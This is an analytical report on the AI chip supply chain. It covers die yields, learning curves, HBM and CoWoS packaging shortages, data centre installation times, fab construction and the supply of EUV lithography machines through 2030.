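Cutting the defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the output of small dies by a tenth but more than doubles the output of large ones. For a company that makes only large dies, this would add as much output as a second fab. Large dies also lose the most output to defects while a process is new, which is one reason why makers of the much smaller chips used in phones usually adopt a process first.

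The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies because real defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several and more of the others have none. A common correction for clustering would raise the 45 percent to about 51. But chips can also fail for reasons other than random defects. They may be too slow or use too much power, or the design may be at fault, as with the Blackwell mask that Nvidia had to change in 2024.

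Designers of AI chips can save many faulty dies because most of the area consists of copies of the same circuit. The full H100 design, for example, has 144 processing cores, but the main server version uses only 132, so Nvidia can switch off up to 12 faulty cores and still sell the chip. If such cores cover three quarters of an 8 cm² die and there are always enough spares, only defects in the other 2 cm² make the chip unusable. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield then rises from 45 to 82 percent.

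Another remedy is to build the processor from several smaller dies, called chiplets. Each 1 cm² chiplet has a yield of 90 percent, so a product with eight of them uses about 9 cm² of wafer instead of 18. This saves wafer area only if the manufacturer tests the chiplets before joining them. If it joined eight untested chiplets, all eight would work only 45 percent of the time, the same yield as the single large die. Chiplets also need extra circuits to communicate, and the manufacturer can lose good ones in packaging.

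AMD's MI300X, a rival to Nvidia's GPUs, has eight computing chiplets of a little over 1 cm² each. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two dies, each near the largest size that a scanner can print in one exposure (about 8.6 cm²). Joining them makes a larger processor possible but does little to improve yield, so Nvidia still relies on spare cores.

### Learning by doing

Early in a new chip's production, as much as 90 percent of output may be faulty, and with experience this can fall to under 10 percent, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). Irwin and Klenow studied how fast costs fall as firms produce more, and whether firms also learn from their competitors' production. They chose DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, because chips from different makers were almost interchangeable and sold at nearly the same price. Their quarterly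 data covered 32 firms and seven generations of chip from 1974 to 1992.

The data contained prices and each firm's shipments but no costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred the costs from a standard model of competition. In this model, a firm with a larger market share earns a larger margin over its costs. If demand falls by 1.8 percent when the price rises by 1 percent, as they assumed, a firm with a fifth of the market has a cost of 1 − 0.2/1.8, or 89 percent of the price. (This cost already allows for the fact that producing a chip today makes later ones cheaper.) They then estimated how it changed with experience:

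cost ∝ E^(−b), where E = own output + α × other domestic firms' output + γ × foreign firms' output

All the outputs are running totals since the start of that generation. Firms would learn only from their own production if α and γ were zero, and as much from a competitor's chip as from their own if both were one.

Costs fell by about 20 percent on average with each doubling of experience, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Estimates for α and γ averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a firm learned about three times as much from one of its own chips as from a competitor's. Whether the competitor was in the same country made little difference. Because the rest of the world typically produced more than three times as much as any one firm, a firm still learned more from its competitors' combined output than from its own. Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although many Americans at the time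 attributed their success to faster learning.

A 20 percent learning rate produces large savings early on and much smaller ones later. Suppose a producer starts a new chip and makes the same number every month. Its total output doubles by the end of the second month, and again by the end of the fourth, eighth, sixteenth and thirty-second. Costs fall by 36 percent between the end of month one and the end of month four, but the last 20 percent cut takes 16 months. A firm that wants to learn quickly therefore has to raise production quickly, even while many of its chips are faulty.

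Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation had an important effect on the next in only two of the seven generations. Newcomers could therefore catch up when the industry moved to a new generation, and seven firms entered the market with the 64K generation while five left. There has been no similar influx of leading-edge foundries in recent years. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July 2026 that even switching to a different foundry takes a customer about five years (TSMC).

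The average learning rate is more reliable than the rates for individual chip generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to change steadily over time for other reasons, the average fell only slightly, to 18 percent. But the rate for 1-megabit chips dropped from 18 percent to 1, and the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19 to 32. Output and time increase together, so it is hard to separate their effects within one generation. The method also requires that firms have spare capacity, which Irwin and Klenow considered reasonable because utilisation had ranged from 43 to 78 percent between 1978 and 1992. Assuming spare capacity would be a mistake for AI chips in 2026. When fabs are full, a high price may only reflect the shortage, so economists cannot use it to infer costs.

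Production volume may also be a stand-in for engineering work. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve came from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, not simply from making more chips. Irwin and Klenow's results are compatible with this, since firms that produce more usually also have more engineers studying the output. Production generates faulty dies and measurements, but engineers still have to use them to trace the faults to a particular machine or step and correct it.

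If Hatch and Mowery are right, a firm can learn faster from the same number of wafers by using more engineers, better inspection or better analysis. But fabrication time still limits the pace, because when wafers take 90 days, engineers can test a change on finished chips and learn from it before trying another only about four times a year. They partly get around this by measuring wafers between steps and running test wafers through only a few layers. Robert Cappel of KLA, which sells inspection equipment, argued in *Battling Fab Cycle Times* that fabs with more thorough inspection also have the shortest fabrication times, because they catch problems early.

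Hatch and Mowery found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only at that site and is lost when the firm moves the process elsewhere. Intel long dealt with this by making its production fabs exact copies of the fab where it had developed the process, down to the machine settings. IBM's engineers reported in 1982 that they shared improvements between memory plants in Germany and Vermont and that yields rose at both. Irwin and Klenow had no data on separate plants, so they could not test how well knowledge transfers between plants in general.

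### The start of 2 nm

Foundries guard their yields closely, and TSMC's public statements about its 2 nm process are mostly indirect. Its annual report describes "excellent progress" in yield during 2025 but gives no number (TSMC). In July 2026 the company expected the rapid start of 2 nm production to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year. The margin fell in the third quarter as shipments of 2 nm chips rose, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026), but only from 67.7 to 66.4 percent because other savings offset part of the effect.

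At the time, 2 nm made up only 8 percent of wafer revenue. Because it still lowered the whole company's margin by 3 to 4 points, 2 nm wafers must have earned a margin roughly 40 to 50 points below that of the others. Part of the reason is the cost of new machines in fabs that are not yet full, and low early yields may also contribute. The margin therefore reflects how expensive a new process is at first, but yield can't be calculated from it.

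The long fabrication time also shows up in TSMC's accounts. Its inventory rose by seven days to 87 in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because it had started many 2 nm wafers that it could not yet sell. Inventory fell to 82 days in the third quarter, as Zhang Yaqi (2026) reports in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

In July 2026 Wei said that a 256-megabit memory test chip made with A14, TSMC's generation after 2 nm, had reached a yield of close to 90 percent, about two years before volume production. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, writes that A14 is progressing faster than 2 nm did at the same stage. Some experience may be carrying over this time, since A14 uses the second version of a transistor design that TSMC introduced with 2 nm.

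A process that yields 90 percent on a memory test chip would yield far less on an AI chip, which is much larger. A memory circuit of 256 megabits fits into a small fraction of a square centimetre. If the test circuit covered a tenth of a square centimetre, the simple yield formula would give about one defect per square centimetre. At that density, if an AI chip had an 8 cm² die and no spare circuits, about one die in 4,500 would work. TSMC's engineers would have to eliminate nine out of ten of the remaining defects to raise the yield to 45 percent.

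## Memory, packaging and installation: the stages after the processor is made

Epoch AI estimates that a finished wafer of processors needs about ten more weeks to become AI chips ready for shipment. Most of that time goes into testing the processors and joining them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Server makers and data centre operators then need at least another month or two to put the chips into use. In 2024 and 2025, shortages of memory and packaging limited the supply of AI chips more than any shortage of processors did. By late 2026, leading-edge wafers were scarce too.

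### Stacking the memory

An AI chip can process data much faster than ordinary memory can supply it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this mainly with more wires. A standard memory module sends data over 64 lines at once, while one stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, uses 1,024. HBM4, the next generation, uses 2,048.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make DRAM wafers layer by layer, much as a foundry makes processors. They etch thousands of tiny holes into the silicon and fill them with copper, so that signals can pass straight through each die. Then they grind down the back of the wafer until it is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, cut out the dies, and stack 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die that routes the data. Tiny solder bumps connect the dies.

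One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of success, 89 percent of 12-layer stacks work, but only 85 percent of 16-layer stacks do. Taller stacks also shed heat less easily. TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* lists yield and heat as risks of the move to HBM4 and 16 layers.

HBM also takes about three times as much silicon per byte as standard memory, according to an estimate by Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis, cited in Borecraft's *Taiwan semiconductor packaging revenue tracker* (2026). If HBM makes up a tenth of the bytes a company produces, it takes about a quarter of the company's wafers (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25). Memory makers can switch existing fabs to HBM, but each extra byte displaces about three bytes of the memory that phones and ordinary computers use. To make more of both, they need new fabs, which take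 years to build.

### Joining memory to processor

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which describes the order of assembly. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, thin pieces of silicon that carry only wiring. It places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on each interposer and solders them down. It then cuts the wafer into separate units and mounts each one on a substrate, a small board that connects the chip to the rest of the server. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia's B300 has eight stacks of HBM3E, so it needs more than 8,000 data lines for memory alone.

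Blackwell chips use a newer version, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges replace the single large interposer. Its yield was low at first, but Nvidia fixed most of the problem in 2024 by changing a mask.

The industry counts CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, which can give a misleading idea of how many chips TSMC can package. A standard wafer fits 21 square interposers that are 50 mm wide but only 12 that are 60 mm wide. If designers moved to the larger size, TSMC would need 75 percent more wafers to package the same number of chips.

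When packaging fails, the manufacturer has to discard the processor and the memory along with the interposer. TSMC's CoWoS yield is now over 98 percent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). At 98 percent, TSMC has to start about 102 packages to finish 100.

### Why finished processors wait

Suppose a foundry makes enough processors for 100,000 AI chips a month, the packaging lines can handle 80,000, and memory makers supply enough HBM for 70,000. Only 70,000 chips are finished each month. Processors for the other 30,000 go into storage every month until memory makers supply more HBM or the designer orders fewer wafers. Extra packaging lines would not help until the memory supply had grown.

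Even without a shortage, Epoch AI estimates that it takes ten weeks to get from a finished wafer to a shipped chip, with a range of 8 to 14. That estimate includes one to four weeks of wafer testing and cutting, then about eight weeks of packaging, final assembly and testing. Manufacturers test processors before packaging them to avoid wasting good memory on faulty ones. The ten weeks don't include the three to four months that the wafer spends in the fab.

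Designers buy the scarcest parts early to protect themselves from shortages. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of the raw materials for GPUs, though Nvidia does not publish a breakdown.

### Tracing the shortage

Epoch AI's May 2026 study of chip components covers the four leading US designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each type the designers produced each quarter, starting from sales and adjusting for unsold stock and manufacturing lags. It then uses each chip's specifications and likely yields to work out how many processor and CoWoS wafers and how much HBM those chips needed. Finally, it divides these amounts by estimates of the world's supply.

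The supply estimates are also indirect, because TSMC does not publish how many wafers it ships for each process generation. It earned about $8 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which makes 400,000 wafers at an assumed $20,000 each. Epoch AI also assumes that TSMC has 90 percent of world capacity, which brings the world total to about 445,000. SemiAnalysis independently estimated TSMC's 3 nm shipments that quarter at 385,000, 4 percent below the 400,000 calculated from revenue.

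| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS supply | Four designers' share of HBM supply |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging capacity was therefore tightest in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded it quickly, and the four designers' share of CoWoS fell to roughly 80 to 85 percent. Over the same period, memory became the bottleneck.

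The behavior of buyers and sellers is better evidence of a shortage than the big AI designers' high share of HBM and CoWoS. All three memory makers had effectively sold out, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even the EUV machines for them. The big AI designers would buy most of the HBM and CoWoS supply even without a shortage, since both have few uses outside AI. Part of the rise in the HBM share also came from US export controls, because Chinese companies stocked up on HBM before the controls took effect in December 2024 and largely dropped out of the market afterwards. The 97 percent figure also depends heavily on Epoch AI's assumptions about Nvidia's inventory.

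Processor wafers were a looser constraint than packaging or memory. The four designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. (The detailed methodology gives 7 percent for 2024 and 10 percent for 2025.) Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so an AI chip designer that wanted more wafers could outbid other buyers. Packaging and memory had few other buyers, so additional supply had to come from new capacity.

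An earlier page by Epoch AI put the four designers' share of CoWoS in 2025 at over 90 percent. It estimated supply over a single 12-month period that started eight weeks before 2025, to allow for the time between packaging and shipment. That period included the last weeks of 2024, when supply was tight, and left out the last weeks of 2025, when capacity was largest. This lowered the supply estimate to about 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, from roughly 640,000 in the later study. The later study's demand estimate, about 560,000 wafers, is 87 percent of its own supply figure but would be 90 to 97 percent of the earlier one. The choice of dates can therefore explain most of the difference, although the two pages also treat inventory differently. The later study is more useful because its quarterly figures show the shortage easing.

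The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

| Component | 2024 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Processor wafers | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for almost two thirds of the increase. Designers made more chips and put more memory on each one. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288. Processor wafers, which need the most advanced fabs, made up only 13 percent of component spending in 2025.

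### Supply in late 2026

*TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, was still calling CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026. In mid-2025, industry sources had wrongly told the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES that a shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely. They expected export controls to reduce demand from China while TSMC and its competitors expanded.

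TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, and estimates for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 130,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI estimates 90,000 to 110,000, based on the trade publications SemiWiki and DIGITIMES. The 130,000 figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a September report by Taiwan's TechNews. For 2027, Chen (2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

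| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–130,000 | Epoch AI, AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

Capacity grew by 30 or 85 percent in 2026, depending on which estimate is right. The higher estimate is more recent but second-hand. It fits better with the talk of 200,000 wafers in 2027, because under the lower estimate TSMC would have to double its capacity in a year to reach that figure. TSMC more than doubled its capacity in 2024, but from a much smaller base. In May, TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce, a market research firm. Growth of 80 percent a year would multiply capacity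 by about 19 over those five years.

TSMC can expand packaging much faster than wafer production, but it still has to wait for machines. Chen gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging tools, so a machine ordered in July 2026 would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest. In July 2026, TSMC had also not finished dividing its orders among equipment makers, who feared that this would delay deliveries further. *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (TrendForce, April 2026) reported that the shortage had spread to substrates and packaging materials as well as tools.

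Outside packaging companies have taken on some of TSMC's overflow. TrendForce relayed a report that the largest, Taiwan's ASE, raised its prices by more than 20 percent in mid-2026; ASE declined to comment. TSMC was considering an increase of up to 20 percent for CoWoS in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, but had not confirmed it.

The evidence on memory is older, from May 2026, when Epoch AI expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027. Memory fabs take years to build, so a sudden end to the shortage later in 2026 would be surprising unless demand fell, and there was no sign of that.

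Much of the spare capacity for making processor wafers has meanwhile disappeared. Newer AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin use the 3 nm process, for which they compete with phone and PC chips. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS packaging capacity were all in short supply in the third quarter of 2026. An AI chip designer can still outbid a phone maker for wafers, but this gets harder as AI takes a larger share of them. Relieving one shortage in late 2026 would probably have added less output than in early 2025, because another shortage would have limited production sooner.

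### Servers and installation

For Nvidia's largest systems, contract manufacturers assemble whole racks, each with 72 GPUs, 36 central processors, networking and liquid cooling, which leaves less work for the data centre. PC Gamer's *Racks packing Nvidia's newest and shiniest AI supercomputer Blackwell Ultra cards* reports that each GPU in one such rack can draw up to 1,400 watts, so the GPUs alone can use about 100 kilowatts. Racks for Rubin can draw up to 250 kilowatts, whereas 16 was common a few years ago, according to theCUBE Research's *CoreWeave's Vera Rubin Bet Shows AI Infrastructure Is Becoming a Full-Stack Game*. Many older buildings cannot power or cool such racks.

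CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, has said more than most operators about how long installation takes. It usually starts with a powered shell, a building with a finished exterior and a power supply but nothing inside. Its staff and contractors then fit the cooling, connect the racks and the network, install the software, and run the machines under heavy load to expose faulty parts. On CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Nitin Agrawal said this takes one to two months on average and the site is typically earning revenue by the third month. CoreWeave has a strong reason to hurry, because it pays rent and its servers lose value before they bring in any income.

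CoreWeave has also given much shorter times. Its *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production* says that the company got Nvidia's GB300 racks running "in a matter of weeks". Its executives told theCUBE Research that they can get GPUs to customers in nearly single-digit days after switching on the power. These times measure different things from Agrawal's one or two months, so the gap doesn't show that CoreWeave has become faster, though it may well have. Agrawal's figure covers the company's average project and starts when CoreWeave receives the building. The figure in days starts when the power comes on, by which time workers may have done much of the fitting out.

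Late buildings can cause longer delays than the installation itself. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion because an outside developer was behind schedule (Fortune, 2025). Some of the revenue was delayed from the fourth quarter to the next one. Chief executive Michael Intrator said there was plenty of power and the challenge was the powered shell, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race*.

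### From specification to first use

The timeline below follows a new AI chip from its specification until a customer first uses it. The fast case assumes an experienced team and no respin, and the slow case assumes a full respin and a building that is finished late. The times for the respin, server assembly and packaging the first samples are rough assumptions.

| Stage | Fast (months) | Slow (months) |
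|---|---|---|
| Specification to tape-out | 12 | 24 |
| Fabricating the first chips | 2 | 3 |
| Packaging and testing them | 1 | 2 |
| Debugging | 1 | 3 |
| Respin | 0 | 6 |
| Fabricating production wafers | 3 | 4 |
| Wafer testing, packaging and final tests | 2 | 3 |
| Server assembly | 1 | 2 |
| Waiting for the building | 0 | 3 |
| Installation | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 52 |

The total runs from just under two years in the fast case to more than four in the slow one. Design and the respin account for 18 of the 29 months' difference. The stages after the production wafers leave the fab take 4 months in the fast case and 10 in the slow one, slightly less than a fifth of the total in both.

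Rubin came close to the fast case after tape-out. Its chips were already in the fab in August 2025, and CoreWeave was offering Rubin systems to customers by 1 October 2026, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026). That makes at least 13 months from tape-out to first use, compared with 11 in the fast case and 28 in the slow one. A company can save more time by starting production wafers before it has finished debugging, but it may have to scrap them if it finds a serious fault.

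A repeat order for a chip already in production takes 7 to 14 months because it goes through only the last five stages, from fabricating the production wafers to installation.

Both cases assume that HBM and packaging capacity are ready when the processors are. If the processors have to wait for packaging tools that nobody has ordered yet, delivery of the tools alone takes at least seven months, which is as long as an entire fast repeat order takes.

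## Building new factories and machines

A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei. Construction is only part of the delay between rising demand and new supply. Companies also wait for permits and machines, and chip makers often start building later, or build less, than their customers would like.

### From an empty site to full output

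Companies rarely publish times for each step, and the steps overlap, so most of the times below are only rough guides.

| Step | Work | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Securing land, water, power and official approval | Months to several years |
| Shell | Foundations, structure and roof | About a year |
| Clean room | Air filters, pipes for gases and pure water, power | Several months |
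| Tool installation | Placing, connecting and testing the machines | Several months |
| Qualification | Running test wafers until the chips are good enough to sell | Several months |
| Ramp | Adding machines, starting more wafers and raising the yield | One to two years |

Few places suit a fab, which needs a large plot in an area with few earthquakes, away from highways and railways whose vibrations would disturb the machines. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. The power supply also has to be reliable. When the Texas power grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's factory there shut down for weeks and the company lost more than $270 million.

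In the United States, a company must pass local, state and federal reviews before it can start building. State and local governments issue most of the environmental permits, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Fabs also need separate permits for the unusual chemicals and gases they use, and these permits can delay a factory even after the building is finished.

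The building shell accounts for 20 to 40 percent of a new fab's cost, and machines account for most of the rest. EUV machines are among the hardest to install. ASML assembles and tests each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, and ships it in 40 freight containers, using 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Its engineers then rebuild and retest the machine in the customer's clean room. The whole process takes many months.

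Engineers qualify the production line by running test wafers and adjusting the machines until the results match those of a working fab. Based on Zhang's dates, installing machines and qualifying the line at TSMC's second Arizona fab will take at least nine months after construction ends.

### Construction times by country

VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020.

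| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |
| All regions | 682 | 22 |

The gap between the United States and Asia widened from the 1990s to the 2010s. American fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while the number of projects fell from 55 to 22. China built 14 fabs in the 1990s and 95 in the 2010s, and the later ones took 675 days on average. Very large fabs, which could process at least 100,000 wafers a month, took little longer than others, at 655 to 731 days depending on the region.

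The count starts when construction does, so it leaves out the months companies spend getting permits. VerWey attributes part of the American delay to permits, but something else must explain most of the measured gap. One likely cause is that American builders don't work around the clock. The construction company Exyte gives this reason in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte's totals, which include permits and design, are about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States.

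Recent projects show a similar range. SK Hynix began building its M15X memory fab in South Korea in April 2024 and opened the first clean room about 18 months later. TSMC's first fab in Japan took 32 months from the start of construction to volume production in December 2024, and its first Arizona fab took about three and a half years. TrendForce found that TSMC, Intel and Samsung had all fallen behind their original schedules in the United States.

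Some American projects took years to start construction. Micron announced a memory fab in New York in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026. Tom's Hardware listed it and SK Hynix's planned HBM plant in Indiana among several subsidised projects that environmental reviews and local protests had delayed.

A company can save time by building where it already has a site. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, compared with Wei's two to three years. TSMC already runs a cluster of fabs there, so it has power, water and staff nearby, and it may have started preparing the site before October.

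### How many EUV machines AI needs

New fabs need EUV machines from ASML. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argued that the supply of these machines will become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. He thinks power and data centres are easier to expand because builders can finish a data centre in less than a year. He also thinks AI chip designers have little capacity left to take from makers of phones and PCs.

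The calculation starts with one gigawatt of data centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips. A pass is one EUV machine printing one layer on one wafer.

| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm processors | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm chips | 6,000 | Not given | 0.9 million together with memory |
| Memory (DRAM) | 170,000 | Not given | 0.9 million together with 5 nm |
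| All wafers | 231,000 | | 2 million |

Patel assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. Chip makers had between 250 and 300 EUV machines in early 2026, and Patel expects about 700 by the end of 2030. If all 700 made AI chips, they could supply 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

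The three and a half ASML lithography machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs around $50 billion. AI companies could therefore afford to pay several times the current price for the machines. But ASML has raised its prices only about as fast as the machines have improved, so it has less financial incentive to expand production than one would expect given the shortage.

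### Checking the machine count

ASML has published higher targets since the interview. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to add 30 percent in 2027. It was also looking into another 30 percent for 2028. (These figures leave out High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer patterns. Intel already uses them in production, but TSMC plans to wait until 2030.)

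| Year | Patel's forecast | ASML's plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | About 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | Not given | About 110, if it goes ahead |
| 2030 | Just over 100 | Not announced |

ASML could thus reach Patel's 2030 output two years early. Its plans would raise the total from 275 machines to about 535 by the end of 2028. By the end of 2030, the total would reach about 755 if production stayed at 110 a year, or about 860 if production kept growing by 30 percent a year.

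But a machine that ASML ships in late 2030 makes almost no chips that year. Counting only machines delivered by the end of 2029 gives 645 to 675, enough for about 185 to 195 gigawatts. The delay in putting machines to work nearly cancels out ASML's higher targets, so Patel's estimate of 200 gigawatts is reasonable if the other assumptions hold.

They may not. In the table below, each row changes one of Patel's assumptions and keeps the others the same.

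| Assumption | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's original figures | 200 |
| Half of all EUV capacity goes to AI | 100 |
| Each memory wafer needs eight passes | 155 |
| Only machines delivered before 2030 count | 170 |
| There are 860 machines in use | 245 |
| Each machine processes 110 wafers an hour | 295 |

Patel estimated that the United States would add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. If all of it used chips that needed as many EUV passes as Rubin, making them would occupy 70 EUV machines, or about a quarter of those in existence. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers use much of the remaining EUV capacity. AI companies can get more of it by paying higher prices, but they are unlikely to get all of it, partly because AI data centres also need ordinary processors.

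Speed is even more uncertain. ASML rates its NXE:3800E, a recent model, at more than 220 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure of 75. Actual production is slower because difficult layers need more light than the rating assumes and machines lose time between jobs. Still, 75 looks cautious for 2030. To keep the calculation simple, Patel left out future improvements, which can be large. ASML (2025) expected customers to add about 30 percent more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with roughly the same number of new machines, because the newer ones were faster. It also sells upgrades for machines already in use. Many are mostly software, so customers can install them without stopping production for long.

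Memory makers, however, may need more EUV passes than Patel's estimate allows. If the 5 nm wafers took 20 passes each, his total of 2 million passes per gigawatt would leave between four and five for each memory wafer. ASML says the latest memory generations need more EUV layers. At eight passes per memory wafer, a gigawatt would take about 2.6 million passes.

Chip designers could also go back to older processes, which split fine patterns between several masks and need little or no EUV. ASML also plans to increase production of the older lithography machines used for these processes by 30 percent in 2027. Patel's interviewer noted that Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, is about a third as fast as a recent Blackwell chip when both use the same number format. Patel replied that the real gap is much larger, citing tests in which Blackwell ran AI models far faster than the previous generation,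 Hopper. However, TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell on versions of the same 5 nm process, so the difference in those tests comes more from design than from the process. Designers could bring some of those design improvements to a new 7 nm chip. It would use more electricity and silicon for the same work, but Patel accepts that buyers might want such chips if the shortage became severe enough.

A limit in gigawatts can also allow more computing power as chips improve. If a later chip does twice as much computation with the same electricity and the same number of EUV passes, the same machines deliver twice the compute.

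### Why ASML cannot simply double its output

An EUV machine makes its light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser. Mirrors then direct the light onto the wafer while the wafer and the mask move at high speed in opposite directions. Patel estimates that each machine has about 18 special mirrors and lenses, mainly from the German company Zeiss. Making 65 machines a year takes roughly 1,200 of these parts, and making 110 takes about 2,000. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make them, and the work requires highly specialised skills. ASML makes the light source in San Diego and, in Connecticut, the part that moves the mask. Each has its own supply chain.

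Those suppliers need time to train people and add equipment, and they need confidence that orders will continue. But ASML's plans show that faster growth is possible. StatementDog's summary of the company's July call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), says further increases depend on coordination with suppliers and better use of existing factories. In September 2026 ASML also started building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

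Demand has grown faster still. In October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML was therefore looking for ways to add more than the 30 percent it had discussed for 2028. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need.

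Three months earlier, TSMC had said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, because it works with toolmakers well in advance. Both companies may be right. TSMC is a very large customer and can reserve machines early, while ASML was describing demand from all its customers, including memory makers and TSMC's rivals. By July 2026 ASML already had nearly all the EUV orders it could fill for 2027, so a chip maker that decided to expand after that would probably have to wait until 2028 for most of its machines.

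Fouquet's statement is stronger evidence for an EUV shortage than Patel's calculation because it rests on actual orders. It supports the timing of Patel's forecast but doesn't show that EUV will be the tightest limit. Fabs, memory and packaging were also in short supply in 2026, and an extra EUV machine can't be used without a clean room to put it in.

### How much chip makers spend

TSMC spent about $40 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2025. SemiWiki reported that it first planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, and in July TSMC raised the range to $60–64 billion. It puts 70 to 80 percent of this into advanced processes and 10 to 20 percent into packaging, testing, masks and other items. Much of the money buys capacity that will not produce chips until 2027 or later.

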